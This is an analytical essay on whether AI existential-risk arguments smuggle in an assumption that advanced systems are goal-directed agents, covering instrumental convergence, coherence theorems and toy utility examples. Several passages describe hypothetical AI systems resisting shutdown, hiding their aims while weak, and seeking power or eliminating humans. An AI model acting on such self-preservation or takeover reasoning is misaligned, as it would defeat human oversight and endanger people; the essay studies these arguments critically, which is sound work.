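# Agency assumptions in AI risk arguments: whether general intelligent agency must be argued for

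## The standard risk argument and where it assumes agency

Many researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. For example, terrorists could use an AI system to design a weapon, or a government could leave a critical decision to inadequate software. In one widely discussed argument, the danger instead comes from the AI system's own pursuit of a goal. People would be an obstacle to that goal, and the system would be better than they are at achieving goals.

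An argument of this kind has to contain a step from "the system is very capable" to "the system is an agent with goals", called the agency premise. Some authors defend this premise at length and give it a number. Others put it in an opening definition or assume it without noticing, so readers may follow the rest of the argument without having had a chance to dispute the premise.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) contrasts power-seeking AI with ordinary accidents, and the contrast shows how much the argument depends on the premise of agency. A nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage and leave contamination that is hard to clean up, but the contamination does not try to resist the cleanup. A capable agent seeking power would resist, and it would be clever enough to work around the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith regards such power-seeking as the most salient route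 from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. A system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm with the power it already has, but it will not fight to keep that power, so it is much harder to see why people would fail to contain it in time.

### The argument in four steps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote down the standard argument as people who work on AI risk tend to put it, and then went looking for the holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The outline has three parts. With the middle part split in two, it runs like this:

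1. Advanced AI systems will have goals. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be "goal-directed".
2. Those goals will differ from ours, because nobody knows how to put a chosen goal reliably into a powerful system.
3. Most goals favour gaining power and resources, so a system whose goals differ from ours comes into conflict with us.
4. Such systems are capable enough to win the conflict, and humans lose control of the future.

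Grace lists three reasons people give for step 1. The first is that goal-directed systems are economically valuable. The second is that machine learning may produce them even when nobody intends to. The third comes from coherence arguments, which say that a system that does not act like a consistent maximiser does worse by its own standards, and so has a reason to become one.

Step 2 assumes that acceptable goals are rare and tempting bad ones are easy to find. For example, a company could profit for a while from an AI set to maximise the company's revenue, until the AI had enough influence to raise revenue in ways that plainly hurt everyone else. Step 4 could happen quickly, if a system invents some overwhelming technology or rapidly improves itself, or slowly, if AI systems accumulate power and resources because they are better at it than people.

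Steps 2, 3 and 4 are all about goals, so if step 1 is false they don't apply, however good their reasoning. A subtler problem, which Grace lists first among the gaps, is that "goal-directed" is vague. The goal-directedness that customers pay for in step 1 may be a different property from the one that produces a zealous drive for control in step 3. If the meaning changes between steps, the argument is invalid, so the term needs a precise definition.

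### Utility functions and instrumental convergence

The most exact notion of having a goal comes from economics. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Since actions usually have uncertain results, an action *a* is judged by its expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the utility of *o* times the probability that *a* leads to *o*.

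EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected utility maximiser is a system that always picks the action for which this sum is highest. Suppose a driver cares only about time, so utility is minus the number of minutes on the road. The ring road takes 30 minutes for certain. The road through town takes 20 minutes with probability 0.7 and 60 minutes with probability 0.3. The expected utilities are −30 for the ring road and −(0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60) = −32 for the town road, so a maximiser takes the ring road. If the probability of the 60-minute journey falls to 0.2, the expected utility of the town road rises to −28 and the maximiser switches. The formula doesn't restrict what the utility function ranks, which could be journey times, numbers of paperclips or degrees of obedience.

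Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals. In the version most later authors use, from *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is survival. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from altering its final goals, since a later version of itself with other goals would work for those instead.

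Agents can conflict over resources even when their goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would suit them both, but they are probably rivals, because either project might fail for lack of energy. An expected utility maximiser has a strong incentive to seek control, because anything that gives it leverage over the outcome is worth having, and in principle everything does. There are exceptions, such as a utility function that is easily satisfied or concerns only the near future.

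Bostrom infers that agents will pursue power from the claim that power is useful to their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent's goals (Goal Realization) from the claim that the agent will pursue it (Goal Pursuit). Money would be useful to Thorstad for many purposes, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because a person who wants money also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most of the paper is about this gap and the wider one between seeking some power and seeking so much that humanity never recovers. Thorstad also notes briefly that the usual argument from usefulness to pursuit assumes that AI systems are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them, often in something like the expected-utility sense.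 The standard argument therefore assumes agency twice, explicitly in step 1 and implicitly in the middle of step 3.

### Three senses of "agent"

A thermostat, a route planner and an ambitious person each count as an agent under some definition. They have very little in common, and a prediction that is reasonable about one can be absurd about another.

A thermostat is an agent in the trivial sense that an observer can describe its behaviour as maximising some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every course of events in which the heating goes on below 20 degrees and off above it, and 0 to every other course of events. A broken thermostat also maximises a utility function, if the function is written to fit its behaviour. Every system is an agent in this sense, so describing a system this way doesn't help predict what it will do.

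A route planner is an agent in the task sense because, given a destination, it keeps finding ways around obstacles to reach it. Calling it an agent lets us predict that if a bridge closes on one route, the planner will propose another. But the driver supplies the destination, and the planner keeps it only until the trip ends. If the driver cancels, the planner does nothing to make the trip happen anyway, and it does not gather better maps between trips.

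The ambitious person is an agent in the own-goal sense, with preferences about the future state of the world that persist across tasks and instructions. Someone who wants to be prime minister keeps that aim through a dozen jobs, does each job with it in mind, and does not drop it when a boss says to. Such a person collects money, allies and favours years before knowing exactly how they will use them. This is an everyday example of instrumental convergence, and it depends on the person having a standing goal that these resources serve.

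Generality is separate from having goals of one's own. A general agent can act towards its goals in many contexts, not only in one task. If the route planner also booked the hotel, answered the mail and negotiated with the insurer, it would be far more general. It might still be an agent only in the task sense, if every job started with an instruction and the system stopped when the job was done. A person with one fixed obsession and few skills is the opposite case, because they have a goal of their own but little generality. Evidence that AI systems are becoming general agents is therefore not yet evidence that they are acquiring goals of their own, though the two could well go together.

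Agents in the task sense can also be dangerous. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system gives tumours to every living human to run its trials faster. The goal comes from a human instruction, and the system need not have any goals once the cure exists. The danger comes from the size of the task and the single-mindedness with which the system pursues it. The standard argument thus needs either agents in the own-goal sense or tasks so large and open-ended, and pursued so relentlessly, that the difference hardly matters for humans.

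The borders are also blurred. Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, then one with a better algorithm, then one that also controls the windows. A system far along the spectrum keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. No physical system can reach the end, because exact utility maximisation takes more computation than anything can perform. Grace therefore uses "pseudo-agent" for any system, including a human, that falls short of exact maximisation but still pushes towards goals.

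A system can have a real tendency to bring about some outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so, and this matters for the risk argument. Grace's example is a household robot that consists of a huge number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Its designer could arrange the reflexes so that the house reliably ends up tidy. The robot would not discover strange new routes to tidiness or tend to make itself pursue tidiness more consistently, since nothing in it searches for ways to make the house tidy. Many authors would call this robot "goal-directed", but it is an agent only in a weak version of the task sense, and step 3 does not apply to it.

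### Where authors put the premise

A quick way to find the agency premise is to replace "superintelligent AI" with "a superb translation program" throughout the argument and look for the first sentence that no longer holds. That sentence is where the argument assumes the AI has goals, which a program can lack even if it translates better than any human.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of an early and influential statement of the worry from 2008, defines an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". The translation program is not intelligent by this definition, however well it translates. This would not matter if the conclusion covered only systems that fit the definition, but the talk opens with a claim about almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed at the conference. Omohundro adds that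 it makes no difference whether engineers build them from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

The talk's best-known example assumes more than the definition requires. Omohundro argues that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off because it could then play no more chess, a very bad result by its own values. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. A program that looks for the best move in the position before it is an agent in the task sense, and it satisfies Omohundro's definition. But being switched off between games is not a bad result by any standard it applies. The robot in the example must value games it has not started, added up over the whole future, and its own part in them, which is a goal in the own-goal sense.

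Omohundro gives a reason to expect such systems to become more like expected utility maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, so a system that can modify itself has an incentive to remove circular preferences. This is a coherence argument in its simplest form, and it assumes that the traveller already has preferences about where to be.

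Bostrom is more careful, but his picture still assumes agency. He takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and proposes the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to compute digits of pi forever. Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. A highly intelligent system with no final goal has no place on this graph. Bostrom words the thesis as a claim about agents, and as such it may well be right. A reader who takes it as a claim about advanced AI in general has added the agency premise without noticing.

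Carlsmith's report is a model of how to state the agency assumption openly, so that a reader who doubts it can see exactly which claim to dispute. The report restricts its argument to systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability. The second is "agentic planning", which means that the systems make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The third is "strategic awareness", which means that those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over humans. The first two of the argument's six premises are that it will become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070, and that there will be strong incentives to do so.

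The definition excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill, because nothing in them comes close to planning with a model of the world. AlphaGo and MuZero, which look ahead in board games, are agentic planners, but AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model an agentic planner, because the model does not use the plan to choose actions that serve an objective. Carlsmith is unsure about some systems, such as AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft. AlphaStar executes long, flexible strategies, but Carlsmith considered it an open question whether it represents the distant consequences of its moves.

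Agentic planning is close to the task sense of agency. Carlsmith does not assume that the planner maximises expected utility, or that its objectives are simple, long-term or constant across situations. He accepts that a system may plan as an agent when it has a task and otherwise have no objectives. This makes the premise easier to believe, but the argument then depends more on its later premises, because a planner whose objective ends with each task has much less use for power. Carlsmith also names muddy abstractions in this area as one of the most likely reasons the whole argument might mislead.

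Other writers see agency itself as the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be very intelligent but have no affordances. High intelligence can therefore exist with little or no agency, which is impossible on Omohundro's definition.

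Disaster can then follow in a few steps. Self-preservation helps with almost any goal, and an agent trying to preserve itself has to avoid shutdown. The surest way to do that is to stop depending on humans and, in the extreme, to get rid of them. None of this requires malice, and while the agent is weaker than humans, it has reason to hide what it is doing. Because Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to agency, they can also propose building AI without it, and most of their paper describes a non-agentic design that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

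Bengio and colleagues base the agency premise on an observation about the industry. They write that the leading companies are trying to build generalist agents that plan, act and pursue goals on their own across almost every task people do. This is hard to dispute as a description of what companies want, but it concerns agents that are general in the range of tasks they can do, and the step to self-preservation also requires lasting goals. Bengio and colleagues recognize that this step needs support, and argue that training by reward and training by imitation of humans can both leave a system with aims that its makers did not intend.

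### From rationality to power-seeking

The agency premise is hardest to see in an argument with no mention of goals, such as the argument that a superintelligence will be rational and will therefore seek power. "Rational" has a technical meaning here. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, they rank every pair of options and never run in a circle), then there is a utility function whose expected value those preferences maximise. According to the argument, a superintelligence is unlikely to have inconsistent preferences, so it would maximise expected utility, and expected utility maximisers seek power.

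The argument's weak point is what the preferences are about. A world-state is a snapshot of the world at one time, and a world-history is the whole sequence of states and actions. Suppose one system ranks world-states by the number of paperclips in existence in 2100. Another gives utility 1 to every world-history in which it answers people's questions and switches off when they tell it to, and 0 to every other history. Both are consistent. More factories, more energy and fewer people with access to the off switch could help the first system, but the second already gets the top score by answering and switching off, so a factory would add nothing. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over world-histories, so requiring this kind of consistency doesn't exclude any behaviour.

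AI safety researchers who debated this step online in 2021 wrote it out as two implications with a blank at the front:

? ⟹ rational over world-states

rational over world-states ⟹ convergent instrumental subgoals

Defenders of the argument have worked on the lower line, but an argument about real AI systems has to begin with the upper line. The word "superintelligence" does not fill the blank there. Some fact about how the system came to be would fill it, for example that its training rewarded it for the state of the world at the end of a task. Another way to fill it, raised in the exchange, is to assume that the agent values some resource only for what it can do with it. An agent that is indifferent to steel for its own sake is free to use steel for whatever it does care about.

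The participants agreed on nearly all of this but still argued over whether the "?" stands for an extra assumption. One view was that it does not, because a coherence argument always concerns preferences over something and so specifies its own domain. If that domain is world-states, the conclusion follows with nothing added. The reply was that choosing world-states as the domain is itself the extra assumption, and not an obviously true one. The conclusion does follow for an agent with consistent preferences over world-states, but someone arguing that people have a real chance of building a catastrophic agent cannot start by assuming such an agent.

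Both sides noted that they were partly disagreeing about the word "assumption". The first view is right about the mathematics, since a theorem about agents with a certain kind of preference takes that kind of preference as given. But the standard risk argument is a forecast, and the reply is the better guide to forecasts. Future AI systems may or may not have consistent preferences over states of the world, so the claim that they will needs its own supporting reasons, whether or not anyone calls it an assumption.

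### Possible minds and the minds that people build

One way to fill the gap in the argument is to say that most possible minds, or most possible goals, have some dangerous feature, so the mind that people eventually build will probably have it too. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says this reasoning is implicit in the classic presentations and that he thinks it is a poor method of prediction.

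Garfinkel uses deliberately silly counterexamples. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows there are 2^100 combinations of open and shut (about 10^30), and only one has every window shut, yet airlines fly with the windows shut. Most possible cars have no working steering wheel within the driver's reach, and most possible buildings have giant holes in the floor. The same applies to preferences. Nearly all the ways someone could want the matter in a room arranged would require tearing the furniture to pieces, because there are far more ways for things to be scattered than to be whole, yet hardly anybody wants that. The result depends on whether the process that produces the thing tends to produce benign designs.

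Garfinkel expects AI developers to correct bad goals, to a considerable extent, as they make systems more capable. If progress is gradual, people should notice bad behaviour in weak systems before strong ones exist. Developers also cannot make a system useful without getting its goals roughly right. For example, a cleaning robot trained only to reduce the amount of dust in a house would throw out dusty valuables and rip open the sofa cushions, and its makers would give up on it long before it became superintelligent. Garfinkel allows that this process might still fail. Training could produce a system whose goals match the intended ones in every situation it has met but diverge in a new one, and such a system might have reason to hide its goals.

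A defender of the standard argument can accept the point about aeroplanes and reply that aircraft engineers know how to shut windows, whereas step 2 claims that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. When designers can't control which option they get, the proportion of bad options is a reasonable guide to the result. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument from proportions depend on a claim about the state of engineering.

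Garfinkel's objection concerns which goals an AI system will have, but it applies equally to whether the system will have any. If most possible superintelligent minds were agents in the own-goal sense, this would not settle which ones companies and training methods will select, and a process that selected for good answers to questions might never produce such an agent. Conversely, even if such agents were a tiny fraction of possible minds, people could still build one by aiming for it, and Bengio and colleagues describe an industry in which money, national rivalry and competition between laboratories all favour more autonomous systems.

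## Testing whether the claim of agency says anything

A claim can support a prediction only if it could turn out to be false. The claim that an AI system will be an agent in the trivial sense is vacuous, because it would be true whatever the system did. This is hard to recognise because the claim is often presented with a correct theorem.

The theorem appears in the argument from rationality to power-seeking. That argument usually starts from the claim that a system that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. We can't expect to catch a superintelligence in such a lapse, because if we could notice it, so could the superintelligence. A superintelligence will therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and defenders of the argument infer from this that it will seek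 power.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the last step. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants that a superintelligence would look like an expected utility maximiser, but replies that everything else does too. He rejects only the argument that AI systems will have goals because intelligence implies it, not the argument that they will have goals because people are likely to build them that way. In later comments, he has said that people probably will build goal-directed agents.

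### A utility function for every behaviour

A policy is a complete rule of behaviour. For every history *h*, meaning everything that has happened so far, it gives the next action *a*. Take any policy at all and define a utility function like this:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Following the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, and any other course of action scores 0 on at least one step. So the policy maximises U. The recipe requires no assumption about what the policy does, so it works for any policy.

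Shah gives examples of agents that nobody would call goal-directed: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a long list of randomly chosen actions. Each maximises a utility function. No one can exploit them with clever trades either, because they have no preferences in the ordinary sense, so no trade can leave them worse off.

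Shah's twitching robot is only a random number generator that drives some motors, but it is easy to mistake for a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible. A superintelligent robot with that goal would be a threat, since a breakdown would end the twitching and guarding its power supply would help to prevent one. Shah's robot does nothing to prevent breakdowns. If it breaks down at noon on Tuesday, the function that fits its behaviour turns out to be one that gave 1 to breaking down at noon on Tuesday.

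The recipe needs changing if a run can end early. Suppose a run can last 100 steps, and only the policy's third action switches the robot off. Following the policy earns 3 points. A robot that skips the third action loses one point but can then follow the policy for the other 97 steps and finish with 99, so the policy does not maximise the sum of its own scores. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that giving 0 for every step from the first deviation onwards fixes this, because the policy's 3 points are then the best available.

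One commenter had already named this kind of function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Nobody can write the function down without first knowing what the system does, so it doesn't help predict what the system will do.

If fitting a utility function were enough to show that something is dangerous, twitching robots and rocks would be dangerous. Shah objects similarly to the popular claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. A function could give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly give 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the error results only in a sore toe. The claim about disaster is plausible for functions that are wrong about some high-level matter, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect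 reality. Those functions are a small, special set that all lead to goal-directed behaviour, so anyone who considers only them has already assumed the agency premise.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) discusses the same dilemma. Goal-directedness follows from the mathematics if the term is loose enough to fit any behaviour, but then it implies nothing about risk. It no longer follows if the term is strict enough to imply something about risk.

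Even a superintelligent system could in principle behave like a twitching robot. It could contain a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of anything it might do, and still choose its actions without using the model. Shah agrees that nobody would ever build such a system, but an argument that relies on what people would build no longer infers goals from intelligence alone.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

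The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem begins with a set of mutually exclusive outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
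- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them is better.

For such a person there is a utility function U over the outcomes such that the person prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility.

The theorem is best understood as a result about recording preferences compactly. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a full record of someone's choices between outcomes has 45 entries. If the preferences are transitive and there are no ties, a ranked list of 10 is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so nobody could list every choice between them, but by the theorem 10 numbers are still enough to record them all. Suppose someone likes apples best and cherries least, and is indifferent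 between a banana and a gamble that yields an apple with probability 0.7 and otherwise a cherry. If the apple is assigned 1 and the cherry 0, the banana gets 0.7. The axioms would have allowed any number between 0 and 1 for the banana.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links its axioms to a utility function but doesn't specify what the outcomes are. They can be fruit, states of the world, or complete histories of the universe. The theorem also doesn't establish that people or machines satisfy the axioms, or that they suffer if they don't, and it contains no claim about strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reviews the results that writers on AI risk cite and finds none stating that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility.

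*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) points out that the axioms concern hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas the claim that a superintelligence will appear coherent concerns what an observer sees it do over time. Once one outcome has occurred, the axioms don't limit how someone ranks the others. For example, a person who has just won a million dollars will probably care less about the next prize, and that isn't a mistake.

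Shah argues that the theorem can add little to an argument about risk. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance where the AI can foresee everything. In that world all lotteries are trivial, so the theorem reduces to the claim that preferences are transitive, and it is hard to believe that human extinction follows from that.

One reviewer of Shah's post thought Shah had misread Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose talks and essays made coherence arguments well known in this field. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky meant only that *if* a system is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Shah doesn't dispute this, but he thinks readers come away with a stronger claim, that the theorem shows there will be goal-directed agents.

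### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers encountered this difficulty before AI researchers did. James Dreier discussed it in a 1996 paper, *Rational Preference*. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. Her preferences seem circular, unless she cares that the Y she turned down and the Y she later took came at different times and alongside different alternatives. Philosophers use the term "fine individuation" for counting options as different on such grounds. With enough of it, no series of choices can violate the axioms of rational preference, and Dreier saw that this threatens to make the axioms trivial.

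Dreier's remedy was to ask the person whether she was distinguishing between the two Ys. If she says she wasn't, she has been inconsistent. John Broome, another philosopher, proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Both remedies rely on something besides behaviour, either the person's testimony or a judgement about what is worth caring about. Neither is easy to apply to forecasts about AI, because nobody can question a system that doesn't exist yet, and it may care about things that people don't find reasonable.

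### Two states and four policies

A small example shows how the claim of agency becomes empty and how it can gain content. Suppose the world has only two states, A and B, and at each step a system can stay or switch. A fixed policy picks one action for each state, so there are four policies. The last two columns show how many of 10 steps end in A.

| Policy | Action in A | Action in B | Starting in A | Starting in B |
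|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | stay | stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always switch | switch | switch | 5 | 5 |
| Settle in A | stay | switch | 10 | 10 |
| Settle in B | switch | stay | 0 | 0 |

Using Shah's recipe, we can show that each of the four policies maximises some utility function over histories. For "always switch", the function gives 1 to switching and 0 to staying, whatever has happened before. We therefore can't rule out any of the four policies by learning that a system in this world maximises utility over histories.

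Now suppose that utility depends only on the state, with one point for each step that ends in A. "Settle in A" is the only policy that earns the full 10 points from both starting positions. "Always stay" also earns 10 from A, but it earns nothing from B. If the points are for B instead, only "settle in B" is optimal. The other two policies are optimal only if A and B are worth the same, and then every policy is optimal. So the claim that the system maximises a utility over states, and isn't indifferent between them, excludes two of the four policies.

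"Always stay" fails because it means choosing A over B in state A and B over A in state B. Both choices can be optimal only if neither state is better than the other. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2024) proves more generally that, in worlds without chance where only the final state counts, some policies are optimal only when all final states have equal value.

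How much this excludes depends on whether ties are allowed. With three states, each one step from the others, there are 27 fixed policies. If two states may tie for best as long as the third is worse, 21 of the 27 are optimal for some utility function. The other six pick a different state from each starting position. If there must be a single best state, only three policies are optimal, one for each state that a system could settle in. Someone who hears that an AI will be "coherent" probably imagines one of these three, though the test that allows ties permits 21.

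In the world with two states, an observer who sees the system only while it is in A can't tell whether its policy is "always stay" or "settle in A". Both produce exactly the same record, however long it runs. The difference would appear only if someone moved the system to B. "Always stay" would then keep it in B, while "settle in A" would take it straight back to A. The risk argument depends on this kind of difference, because it predicts that an AI system will undo people's attempts to change its situation.

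### Restricting utility to states of the world

The natural response to the objection is to add a condition. Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion*, a wiki page on the 2018–2020 debate, states the amended claim as "EU maximizer + X" (EU stands for expected utility) and lists several candidates for X. Each candidate gives the claim some content and needs its own supporting reasons.

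The two-state example assumed that utility depends on world-states. Most people also assume this when they call circular preferences irrational. In Ngo's version of Omohundro's circular trip, an agent pays $50 for each leg from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If the agent cares about states, it has spent $150 to end up where it started, but if it cares about histories, it may simply like travelling in circles.

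To apply the condition to behaviour over time, Ngo gives each state *s* a fixed value *r*(*s*), and adds the value of whatever the agent can reach from there:

V(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + max over *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)

Here *s′* is a possible next state, and P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. An agent's behaviour is coherent if there are values of *r* for which every action it takes is the best one by this formula. Ngo knows of no theorem showing that an agent must have preferences of this kind, and finds two serious difficulties.

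The definition excludes sensible aims that concern how things happen as well as how they end up. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world shows whether they have succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. A musician who wants to play a great song all the way through would not be content to play the last note with a false memory of the rest. Other people care about keeping promises or following rules. The definition also leaves out the limited AI services that the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed, which have bounds on the time and resources they use. It therefore excludes, without argument, many of the designs that sceptics of the agency premise have in mind.

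The other difficulty is that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. If such details make it a different state, restricting utility to states rules out no behaviour. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and both lead to prize rooms A and B. A system that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door is inconsistent, unless the prizes are equally good. But if the description of each state includes the door the system used, then "in A by the front door" and "in A by the side door" are different states, and the same behaviour is optimal. If every state contains traces of the route to it, no two routes lead to the same state, so any path is the best way to the state it ends in.

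So the states have to be coarse and describe only the features that matter to people. Ngo concludes that it is then better to talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly a matter of judgement, than to use formal coherence to predict real behaviour. (Ngo later lost confidence in the formal definitions but still stood by the main argument.) That conclusion may concede too much, because "The system will consistently prefer more money to less, whatever route it takes" is a clear claim that observation could refute. The difficulty shows that the forecaster chooses the coarse features and has to explain why an AI system would care about those features in particular.

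One way to choose these assumptions is to consider what resources the system needs. A critic of Shah argued that *E. coli* has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food, so a coherence theorem can have nontrivial consequences for it, which might turn out to be wrong. Shah agreed. We can derive predictions once we name a resource that the system values only for its uses, like the steel in the earlier example. The right assumptions are often obvious for a particular organism or machine. Shah objects to arguments that leave them out and rely only on the claim that the system is intelligent.

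### Situations that did not occur

An observer who knew what the system would do in B could immediately distinguish the two policies that look alike in A. This suggests judging a system by its whole policy, including its behaviour in situations that never arise.

That is not enough on its own, because Shah's utility function covers every history, whether or not it happens, and so fits the whole policy just as well as the part an observer sees. The extra information becomes useful when combined with a restriction on what utility may depend on, as in the table of four policies. Shah accepts that the claim of expected utility maximisation need not be vacuous for someone who has this information, but asks how someone making an abstract argument about future AI could get it. Researchers can put an existing system in the unusual situation and watch what it does. If nobody has built the system,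 a statement about what it would do in B is itself a forecast, and that forecast doesn't follow from calling the system "intelligent".

### Penalising complicated utility functions

Shah's function is suspicious partly because it is contrived, since it has to contain the system's entire behaviour, action by action. By contrast, a person who wants to be prime minister has an aim that fits in one sentence and explains thousands of actions. One could therefore count a system as an agent only if a goal gives a short explanation of what it does.

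Laurent Orseau and co-authors made this precise in *Agents and Devices* (2018) by comparing two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's outputs for its inputs directly, while an agent description gives a function that the system optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from observed behaviour, the probability that the system is an agent. If shorter descriptions start out as more probable, the longer agent description must predict the behaviour better to end up more probable than the device description.

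Suppose, for illustration, that with the map given, a general planning procedure takes 200 bits to write down and a destination takes 20. Describing a route planner as an agent then takes 220 bits. Describing it as a device requires a table of the correct turn at each junction, at 2 bits per junction. The device description is shorter in a village with 10 junctions, where the table takes 20 bits, but the agent description is shorter in a town with 1,000 junctions, where the table needs 2,000. The case for calling something an agent thus grows with the number of situations in which it reaches the same end. In the world of two states, even "settle in A" is better described as a device, because a table with two entries describes it completely.

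The twitching robot fails this test, as it should. "Make random movements" is a very short description of its behavior. Describing the robot as an agent would require adding a planner, a model of the world and a utility function containing a record of every twitch, without improving the predictions.

Physical limits are another reason to ignore very complicated functions. A policy that assigns an arbitrary action to every history is a lookup table with an entry for each one. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are 2^300 possible histories, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so every real system must generate its behaviour from something much more compact. A critic of Shah argued that this limit recovers much of the original argument, since it is harder to build a powerful system that doesn't care about states in some intuitive sense. Shah replied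 that a randomly twitching robot is easy to build. Many compact systems therefore have no goals.

A related proposal from 2019 counts a system as goal-directed if the best way for you to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. Shah thought this was too broad. Some of his relatives talk about their laptops as though the machines had aims, and that may be the best model available to someone without technical knowledge, but it is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. A defender of the proposal replied that it should also count a mouse as an agent, and nobody thinks mice are a threat. On this view, the danger grows with the power of the optimiser in the best model, so showing that a system is an agent isn't enough to show that it is dangerous. The reply is a good one, but a forecaster still has to show which model will be best for systems that don't exist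 yet.

Passing the test is also not enough for the standard argument. The shortest good description of a chess program probably mentions winning the current game, so the program counts as an agent in the task sense. But that description doesn't mention later games, and Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off only if it had an interest in those too. The inference would be stronger if engineers had explicitly written a utility function into the system. Shah expects a system that maximises such a function to behave in a goal-driven way most of the time, since people can write down only fairly simple functions.

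Issawiki lists two further conditions that would support predictions about power. The first is that the system can turn extra resources into extra utility. Under this condition, one can prove that an optimal system will take the resources unless it values leaving them alone. But the twitching robot doesn't meet the condition, and neither does a system that already gets maximum utility by answering questions and switching off on request. The second condition is that the system has a "typical" reward function. In the underlying mathematical work, the reward for each state is drawn at random, and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. For most such draws, the best policy moves towards states from which more final states can be reached, and only rare draws favour twitching. This result is about random goals, so applying it to AI requires an argument that the goals produced by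 training resemble random draws in the relevant way. Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows is a reason not to assume they do.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the missing premise

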